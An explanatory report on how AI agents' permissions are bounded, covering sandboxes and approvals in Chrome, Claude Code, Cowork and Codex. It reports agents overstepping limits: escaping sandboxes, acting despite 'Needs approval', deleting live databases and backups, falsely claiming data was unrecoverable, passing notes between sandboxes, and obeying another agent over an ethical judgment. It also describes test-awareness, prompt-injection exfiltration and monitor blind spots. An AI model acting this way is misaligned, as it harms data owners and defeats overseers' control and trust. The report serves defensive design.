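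The two studies agree that an open conversation can change people's minds. They point in different directions because most everyday conversations with a chatbot give it little opportunity to argue about a particular policy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message and then accept it. If a share $r$ of people receive an argument that moves them by $d$ points on average, then

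$$\text{average shift} = r \times d.$$

If covert arguments were as effective as the open conversation, so that $d = 21$, an average shift of 1 point would mean that only about one person in 21 had received the equivalent of a full conversation. Covert arguments may be weaker, though, because arguing at length would reveal that the chatbot was trying to persuade.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into political arguments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the persuasive effects measured in studies have carried over to the real world. This is a strong objection for mass politics, but a weaker one for an agent that needs approvals. The agent decides when to send a request and how to argue for it. The approver has to read every request, and so receives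 the message nearly every time, which puts $r$ close to one.

However, an approver may be harder to persuade than a survey participant because she knows the business, can check the agent's claims and may lose her job over a bad payment. Neither experiment measured how often approvers accept requests they should refuse.

Telling the approver that a message comes from an AI may not help. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. People tended to think an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

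Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially strengthen or weaken belief, but later corrections reversed the gains in false belief. For large payments, this favours a second approver who hears from someone other than the agent. Instructing the models to give only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them, though its refusals don't show that it lacked the ability to persuade.

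### Ability and inclination

Two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's November 2026 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

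These tests measure different things. The chance that an agent crosses a boundary is

$$P(\text{crosses}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries}).$$

AISI told its models to take over the network, so they were almost certain to try, and the result measures their ability to succeed. Anthropic's sandbox was easy to escape, so its rates mostly measure how often a model tries. Multiplying a number from one test by a number from the other would not give a real risk, because the tests used different models, tasks and boundaries.

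A more capable model can exceed its assigned scope less often. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's network, but it exceeded its scope about half the time in OpenAI's own test. GPT-6 Astra solved the network and exceeded its scope 0% of the time in the same test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. However, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers did find Astra exceeding its scope, so the 0% score doesn't mean that the behaviour has gone.

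Low rates also add up. If an agent has a 3.1% chance of crossing a boundary in each of 22 separate situations, the chance that it crosses at least one is

$$1 - 0.969^{22} \approx 50\%.$$

A model's low inclination to do harm reduces the expected harm but not the worst possible harm. Greater ability can increase the worst possible harm, because a model that can break the system enforcing its permissions can take actions those permissions were meant to prevent.

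### Safeguards off and nobody watching

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests and warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect performance with them on. A member of the public would find it harder to get the same help. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

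Whether the safeguards should count depends on the threat. They are relevant when a user wants to misuse the model. But if the model itself may have harmful goals, its refusals are part of the behaviour in doubt. A separate program that checks the model's requests and blocks dangerous ones can still count, because it belongs to the enforcer and can work even if the model is hostile.

The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). An attacker in that position can make many mistakes without being stopped. AISI says that one of its earlier simulations, which a model first completed in April 2026, has 32 steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, an attacker would have a 19% chance ($0.95^{32}$) of finishing unnoticed. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows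 that even moderately alert defenders could make a large difference. Defenders would also have had time to respond in the December test, where the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

A set-up error also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended, and the network was small and had no real users. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model's success did not extend to fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

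Other limits of the tests could make the models look less able than they are. AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. In April, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when the model reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

The December result therefore shows that some models can break ordinary network defences when nobody responds. It doesn't measure how likely they are to succeed against a company with alert defenders, and it doesn't cover small enforcers such as seL4, which has far less code to attack. A designer who can't count on someone watching should assume that a large, complicated enforcer may fail against these models.

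### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In one test reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Let $w$ be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, $r_s$ the rate at which it crosses the boundary in those scenarios, and $r_u$ the rate in the others. The rate that testers observe is

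$$r = w\,r_s + (1-w)\,r_u.$$

Since $r_s$ can't be negative, $r_u$ can be at most $r/(1-w)$. For an observed rate of 3.1%, this gives:

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 77.5% |

The 96% comes from a different test, so the last row is only an illustration. It shows that a low average can reveal very little about a model that is nearly always suspicious. The true rate in unsuspecting cases could also be zero.

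Suspicion could distort the result in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check, or it might take the files because it thinks the situation is fake and nobody will get hurt. It might also suspect a test without writing this down, and testers would then underestimate $w$. But if a model is just as suspicious during real work, its behaviour there may resemble its behaviour in tests.

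Evidence of ability is less vulnerable to this problem, at least when the model succeeds. A model that takes over a network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model could have done badly on purpose. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring had found no instances of deliberate underperformance in Mythos 5.1, although an outside tester had seen the model read files outside its sandbox.

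## How deployed products divide reading from acting

A company that sells an agent has to set the agent's permissions before knowing what customers will ask for, and customers who find the limits annoying can turn them off or stop using the product. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described the limits they chose, and researchers have begun to study how people behave under them.

### Chrome's two lists of websites

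The agent in Google's Chrome browser can work while its user is logged in to a bank, a mailbox and several shops. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that visits both could carry the data across. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that keeps two lists of sites for each task, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent may read sites on either list, but may click and type only on those in the read-writable list.

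Suppose a user asks the agent to order the ingredients for a recipe:

1. The planning model proposes a recipe site and a grocery shop.
2. A gating function decides whether each site is relevant to the request. It doesn't see untrusted web content, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly.
3. The recipe site goes on the read-only list and the shop on the read-writable list.
4. Chrome doesn't send the model anything from other sites, including advertisements embedded in the recipe page.

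The agent can copy the list of ingredients from the recipe site to the shop's site, but it can't type the user's home address into a comment box on the recipe site. It can move data from a site on either list only to a site on the read-writable list. With $r$ read-only sites and $w$ read-writable ones, this leaves $w(r+w-1)$ routes from one site to another. With five sites, there are 4 routes if the agent can act on only one, and 20 if it can act on all five. The lists don't prevent a leak between two sites that both need to be writable, such as a mailbox and a public forum.

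Chrome has a fixed check that allows model-written web addresses only if they are already known and public, to stop the model from leaking private details in them. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to pause before the agent buys something or sends a message.

Chrome can enforce the lists mechanically, but a separate Gemini model judges whether a new site is relevant when the agent wants to visit it. The first version didn't yet keep a separate list of sites that the agent could read but not act on. Parker explained in December 2025 that it tracked only the read-writable sites while Google learned how the restrictions affected people's tasks.

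### From prompts to a sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could judge a command for themselves. Within weeks, though, it saw signs of approval fatigue, meaning that people paid less attention to each request as more came in. Users approved about 93% of the requests.

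Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces:

| Action | At launch | Inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change a file in the project folder | Ask | Allowed |
| Change a file elsewhere | Ask | Blocked |
| Run a command | Ask | Usually allowed, within the other limits |
| Use the network | Ask | Blocked by default |

With the sandbox, users answer 84% fewer prompts. The agent can still read widely, so confidentiality depends on controlling what leaves the computer. If the user gives a command network access, that command may be able to send out whatever the agent has read.

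The user can also let a command run outside the sandbox. A process that can run commands this way decides for each one whether to apply the limits, and Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user or a persuasive planted instruction could get it to make an exception.

Willison (2026) argues in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that people who must approve every action soon do so by reflex, and that a sandbox has the advantage of not depending on any model's judgement. His company's prototypes keep the agent outside the sandbox and run only its commands inside. The user chooses which folders the commands can see and whether each one is read-only or read-write. The prototypes can also let an agent use a key without seeing it. The agent sends a request without the key, and a proxy adds the key before forwarding the request to an approved website.

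### Folders in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Anthropic decided it couldn't expect an office worker to judge commands that a developer might understand, so it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgment. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only Cowork's own settings folder and the folders the user has chosen to share.

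Each shared folder is set to read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only might suit signed contracts, and read-write might suit drafts. Read-write without deletion might suit receipts that the agent has to rename and annotate. It would stop the agent from deleting the originals during a clean-up, although the agent could still erase a file's contents by editing it.

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where nothing could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the user had no working agent to help find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. It says this made little difference to security because the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach.

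Withdrawing access proved harder than granting it. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that Cowork users couldn't withdraw access to a folder from within the app. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them. Cowork lacked the kind of switch for withdrawing access that David Redell described in 1974.

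### The three modes of Codex

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent's commands can do (the sandbox mode) and when Codex has to ask the user (the approval policy). The table, based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, shows the three sandbox modes, the first two with the usual approval policy and the third with no approvals.

| Mode | Read files | Edit the project folder | Edit elsewhere | Use the network |
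|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Workspace-write | Yes | Yes | Ask | Ask |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files, and read-only for other folders. OpenAI calls the third mode "danger-full-access" and doesn't offer it to its own staff in the internal settings it has published. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces limits on file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows.

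Codex keeps some files read-only even inside a writable folder, including the project's version history and Codex's own settings directory. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a scientific computing platform, explains the danger that such rules address. Agents on that platform can read freely and edit the user's project files without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because some files there control the agents' permissions. An agent that could alter those files could grant itself every other permission.

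Codex also has a newer system of permission profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as in beta. A profile marks each path as read, write or deny, and each internet domain as allow or deny. A developer can make a project writable but deny access to the files in it that contain passwords.

In these profiles, "write" includes permission to read. Cowork's folder settings and Chrome's lists also have no option for changing something without reading it, which Bell and LaPadula called append. A company that wants an agent to file complaints without reading earlier ones would have to give it a tool that can only add a file.

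The cloud version of Codex separates permissions by time. During a setup phase, programs can use the network and any secrets they need to install software. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Unless the user asks for live results, web searches use an index that OpenAI maintains, so the owner of a page doesn't receive a request each time an agent looks at it.

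### What a tool's author declares

An agent can also connect to tools that other companies run, and its harness needs some way to tell a harmless tool from a dangerous one. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author attach annotations. Three of them bear on permissions:

- `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves its surroundings unchanged.
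- `destructiveHint` indicates whether it may destroy something.
- `openWorldHint` indicates whether it deals with the outside world or only with a closed system.

Searching the staff directory and searching the web are both read-only, but a web search sends the query to an outside company. Suppose an agent is helping a company prepare a secret takeover of a firm called Harbour Foods, and it searches the web for "Harbour Foods debts before acquisition". The search changes nothing, but it gives whoever runs the search engine a strong hint about the takeover. Microsoft's rule that such a tool should receive only public arguments (here, the words in the query) would have stopped this search.

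With labels like those in FIDES, the agent can avoid needing approval by doing its web research before it opens the takeover file. Microsoft also uses the annotations to label tool results, marking those from open-world tools as untrusted and those from tools that require a login as private.

An annotation is only a claim by the tool's author, who may be careless or dishonest. Anthropic points out that whoever runs a remote tool can also change what it does after the user has approved it. If a tool is marked as both read-only and destructive, OpenAI's Codex asks for approval. The prompt may be unnecessary, but wrongly trusting the read-only label could let the agent delete a database without asking.

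### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for whether prompt injection could let someone steal data. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

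Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea but covers damaging actions as well as theft. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Here are three of Meta's examples:

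| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the designer limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't visit addresses it has composed itself |
| Web researcher | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter removes material from untrusted authors |

The properties can change during a session. An agent might search the web with no access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal files. Communication has to stay off after that, because any instruction planted in the web content is still in the agent's prompt and could make it send out what it read in the files.

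Willison objected to treating A and C as a safe pair, because an agent that reads strangers' text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even if it never sees anything private. For example, if an agent maintains a public web page, an attacker could make it fill the page with fraudulent links.

Meta's definition of B partly answers this, because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. On that reading, an agent with only A and C can change things freely, but only where the changes matter little, such as in a test environment. If the web page matters, access to it counts as B, and the agent has all three properties. The rule therefore depends on the designer recognising what is sensitive. Meta also states that an agent can satisfy the rule and still send spam, make mistakes or hold excessive privileges.

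A stricter rule, resembling the trusted-action rule in FIDES, could forbid any agent to combine A with C without supervision. Of the eight possible combinations of the three properties, Meta's rule requires supervision only for the one that includes all three. The stricter rule would also require it for A and C without B. Meta's web researcher uses that combination, so it would need approval to fill in a form.

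Meta relies on people for many of the remaining cases, and it acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

It is tempting to read the 93% approval rate in Claude Code as proof that users weren't paying attention. But a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Let $q$ be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, $g$ the share of harmless requests that users approve, and $b$ the share of harmful ones they approve. Then

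$$0.93 = (1-q)\,g + q\,b.$$

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. An overall approval rate of 93% could then mean that users catch every harmful request ($b = 0$) and approve 93.9% of the harmless ones, or that they miss every harmful request ($b = 1$) and approve 92.9% of the harmless ones. The overall rate therefore can't be used to tell how many harmful requests users catch.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent at OpenAI that decides on requests in the user's place. It approves about 99% of them, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, and fatigue can't be the reason because the reviewer is software.

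Telemetry records what people clicked in a very large number of decisions, but to measure $b$ a company would also have to know which requests were harmful. The 84% reduction has the same limitation, since it is a reduction in prompts, not accidents.

Anthropic's data also show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may have learned to supervise the whole task instead of each step. Trusting people may also be more likely to keep using the product and so become experienced. Anthropic doubts that interruption is enough, because drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands.

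The telemetry doesn't show which actions go too far, but in an experiment the researcher decides this in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of handling permissions: approving each action, leaving the decision to an automated reviewer, and writing standing rules. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules they wrote blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. People may be more careful when their own files are at stake, but this result is much stronger evidence of poor approvals than a high approval rate is.

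### What 203 developers reported

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. It asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type.

Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was too small to rule out chance. A developer reviewing code can reread a finished text, but approving an action requires them to predict its effects in the middle of other work. An action can also do damage that never appears in the code, such as exposing a password.

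People were most careful about letting an agent read secrets or other sensitive files, which only 21% often allowed without close review. They were least careful about letting it use the internet, outside services or connected tools, through which data can leave, and 36% often allowed this without close review. In its usual mode, Codex lets the user decide whether to allow network access.

Of the people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at requests and didn't compensate with more safeguards.

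A survey can cover attention and motives, which telemetry doesn't record, but people may misremember or present themselves as more careful than they are. These 203 respondents were volunteers who remained after the researchers screened 583 submissions for duplicates, bots and careless answers. Approving a familiar command at a glance may also be sensible. The researchers didn't ask whether people had approved some commands in advance, so the survey can't show how many requests they saw or how many of their quick approvals were mistakes.

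### Walls that keep monitors out

Many companies install security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers and raises an alarm when one behaves suspiciously. This software can't detect what the agent does inside Cowork's virtual machine, which looks like a single program from outside. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

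Ideally, a monitor can observe the agent without changing anything, and the agent can neither observe nor alter the monitor. An ordinary virtual machine doesn't provide this one-way view by itself, so engineers have to build it, and the code they add is another part of the enforcer that might fail.

The alternative is to move components outside the virtual machine. Anthropic did this with the tools that users install on their own computers, partly because they were hard to audit there. The tools became easier to inspect, but the virtual machine no longer limits what they can do. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install.

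Monitoring also copies whatever the agent has handled. Codex can send a company records of the agent's tool results and of each approval decision, but OpenAI leaves this off by default. When a company turns it on, the records still omit the text of users' requests unless the company chooses to include it, because that text may contain source code or other sensitive data. Only 20% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

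Logs may also fail to reveal that an attacker has hijacked an agent through prompt injection. As Anthropic notes, the record may show only a successful and authorised call. An investigator would still need to know what the agent had read beforehand and what the user had wanted.

### Why permissions widen

Strict limits on an agent can lead users to remove its limits altogether. Codex had no sandbox on Windows when David Wiesen joined its engineering team in September 2025. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read, or switch to full access and approve nothing. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with approvals pushes users towards full access, where the environment enforces no rules. A company that wants users to keep some limits in place therefore has a reason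 to make them less strict.

OpenAI's automated reviewer is one such compromise. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but the reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

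The reviewer makes long unattended tasks practical, and it may well judge better than a person who has already answered hundreds of prompts that week. But in this snapshot, a model alone approved 713 actions that crossed the sandbox boundary. Anthropic has a similar feature for Claude Code, which catches about 83% of the agent's overeager actions before they happen.

Users can't always tell when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that Claude sometimes went ahead anyway, in one case creating an email draft. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this without blocking the tool entirely. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser.

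Past approvals can also widen permissions by accident. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that time pressure, among other things, affected how closely people checked an agent. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have been tired. A system that learned from those approvals would give the agent standing permission for actions the user had approved without paying attention.

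The largest pressure to widen agents' access comes from their growing ability to replace days of skilled work, which means a company loses more by restricting them. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance that an agent will cause a $100,000 loss. A year later, a better agent has only a 0.1% chance of failing, but the company wants to give it access that could cause a $500,000 loss. The expected loss falls from $1,000 to $500, so the wider access looks worthwhile even before the company counts the extra work done, although the worst-case loss is five times as large. Anthropic describes its own decisions similarly, saying that the value lost by not deploying an agent can tip the balance "heavily toward adoption".

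The same pressure can lead companies to add safeguards if customers want them before handing over more work. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of its actions, or a way to undo them. Undo works better for what an agent changes than for what it reads. A developer who can restore every file loses little by letting an agent edit without asking, but restoring a file doesn't bring back a copy the agent has already sent to a stranger.

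## What incidents show about permission boundaries

A backup protects the owner only if the agent can't delete it along with the original. In February 2026 an agent deleted a live database and its automatic backups using permissions its owner had given it.

### Deleting with permission

In a widely reported case from July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he restored it. As with Summer Yue's inbox, the only safeguard was an instruction in a prompt. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep agents' development work in a separate database from the live one.

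The February case is better documented. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, an online course site. He was setting up a second website with Claude Code and Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers by comparing a plan with a record of what already exists. The record was on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied over the record from his old computer. The agent loaded that record and had Terraform remove everything it listed. This took down the live site and deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

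The set-up mistake on the new laptop would have done much less damage if the agent had been able to delete only what it had created that evening. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to that small mistake, and Grigorev also blames himself. To save 5 to 10 dollars a month, he had overruled Claude's advice to keep the two sites separate. He had also read the agent's reason for using the broader command, found it logical and let the command run.

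Two months later, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database. Abdelwahab gives the cloud provider Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token in a file on the user's machine, and the token covered everything in the account. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the token was created for managing web domains. Railway offered single-project tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

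The press has reported other cases in less detail. According to Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026), an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the AI also deleted a year of lecture notes.

| Case | What the agent could do | What would have been enough |
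|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change and delete live data | Change a development copy |
| DataTalks.Club | Remove anything on the site's cloud servers | Propose a plan, and delete only what it had created |
| PocketOS | Use a token for the whole account | Use a token that could change only domain settings |
| Lecture notes | Delete the files | Edit the files, with earlier versions kept out of its reach |

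Delaying deletions can help when nobody has set the right permissions. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route. The delay protects data only if somebody notices it is missing within those 48 hours. A rental firm would notice within minutes that its booking system had stopped working, but it might not open an archive of old contracts for months.

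The agent must also be unable to remove the delay. Grigorev switched on a setting that protects his database from deletion, but notes that a command can switch it off. The setting would stop a careless agent, but it would stop a determined one only if that agent lacked permission to change it. Backups need the same separation. If the agent can't reach nightly backups, the worst deletion loses a day's data, and restoring the rest takes time.

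### An approved address

Anthropic found that a list of approved network addresses could grant more than its engineers had intended. Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the list included them. An outsider then reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the traffic was going to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

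Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function offered by any service at that address, which in this incident included storing files in a stranger's account.

This differs from the confused deputy case, in which a program misused its own permission. Here the attacker supplied the key to the receiving account, so keeping the user's passwords and keys out of the sandbox would not have prevented the leak. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the key issued to that Cowork session. The check runs on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

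CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a similar gap in an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent's permission specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends that every permission specify a person, an action, an object and the conditions that apply. For Cowork, such a permission might allow the agent to send this user's questions to the model during this session. An upload to somebody else's account would fail because neither the person nor the action would match the permission.

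### A request from the right person

Many defences against prompt injection assume that the danger comes from strangers' text and that the user's own request is safe. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested this assumption by sending an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, presented as an ordinary request from a colleague. The prompt included routine set-up steps and an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

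If the runs were independent, 24 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 99.9%. That rate applies only to this prompt, and doesn't show how many employees would fall for such a message or how many other malicious prompts would work as well. It is still strikingly higher than the 0.1% Anthropic measured for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, though the tests differ. Anthropic's defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. The company adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

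FIDES would also count this request as trusted. Its permitted-reader rule would block the message only if the developer enforced that rule for trusted prompts too.

Claude Code had permission to read the credentials and to contact the outside address. Removing either permission would have stopped the leak. A proxy that supplies the credentials would let the agent use the cloud service without reading them.

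### Checks at the wrong moment

A permission check can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three weaknesses in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a project's settings took effect while Claude Code was starting, before it asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic has since made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing those settings.

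*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran files that coding agents had permission to write. Developers could narrow this gap by requiring approval for changes to such files.

Blocking an agent's action can also do damage. Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. The reviewing model allowed a harmful program to start. In a few runs the agent noticed the program and tried to stop it, but the reviewing model blocked the attempt. Removing an option from an agent can't increase the worst harm it could cause, but it can increase the expected harm if that option is the clean-up.

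### Notes between separate sandboxes

According to OpenAI's technical report on its 2026 incident, agents in training and testing had access to an internal service for fetching software packages. The same access let them leave notes for one another, and they later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. Letting the agents fetch packages but not store anything would have prevented the notes, although an agent can also send a message through a read request.

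Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, argues that such notes could be a problem even if no agent escapes. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet instructions left in the shared service changed what other agents did. In the notation for chains of access, the route is

$$\text{agent 1} \rightarrow \text{package service} \rightarrow \text{agent 2}.$$

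If $n$ agents can all read and write the same store, there are $n(n-1)$ routes from one agent to another through it, or 999,000 for a thousand agents. An inspector who examined each sandbox separately could find them all intact and miss every one of these routes.

The agents also gave a lot of weight to each other's messages. One had decided that attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was "clearly unethical". Green recounts that it reversed this decision when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

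Green worries most about cases where the shared store is email, a chat system or a folder of documents. A malicious message could hijack one personal agent and make it send the same message to others, as a computer worm does. Each agent could stay in its sandbox throughout and do only what its permissions allow. Green says OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such messages, but he says he knows of no case outside research.

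Let $k$ be the number of new agents that read what a hijacked agent sends, and $p$ the chance that each of them obeys and passes it on. One hijacked agent then hijacks $kp$ others on average. If $kp$ is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching about $1/(1-kp)$ agents in total. If it is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of new agents.

| Agents reached by each message ($k$) | Chance that each obeys ($p$) | New hijacked agents per agent ($kp$) | Expected total |
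|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | About 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | Keeps growing at first |

Training lowers $p$, and permissions can lower $k$, for example by requiring approval for any message to more than ten people. The two values of $p$ are close to the rates Anthropic measured for single and repeated attacks on Opus 4.7, but a real worm could succeed more often because an attacker can test many messages in private and release only the best one. If most people's agents run on the same model, a message that works on one will probably work on many others. A single text can work reliably, as Anthropic's phishing prompt did, though that prompt had the advantage of coming from the user.

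Anthropic also ran into a mild version of the problem. After the phishing exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's chat system, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. Staff then added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Can engineers repair the boundaries?

Many security specialists reply that these were faults in particular boundaries, which competent engineers can repair. Green accepts much of this, but thinks AI companies have done containment so badly that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes a freely available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with a suitable harness. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

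The Cowork leak, which had a clear cause and a narrow fix, supports the reply. Anthropic says the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself.

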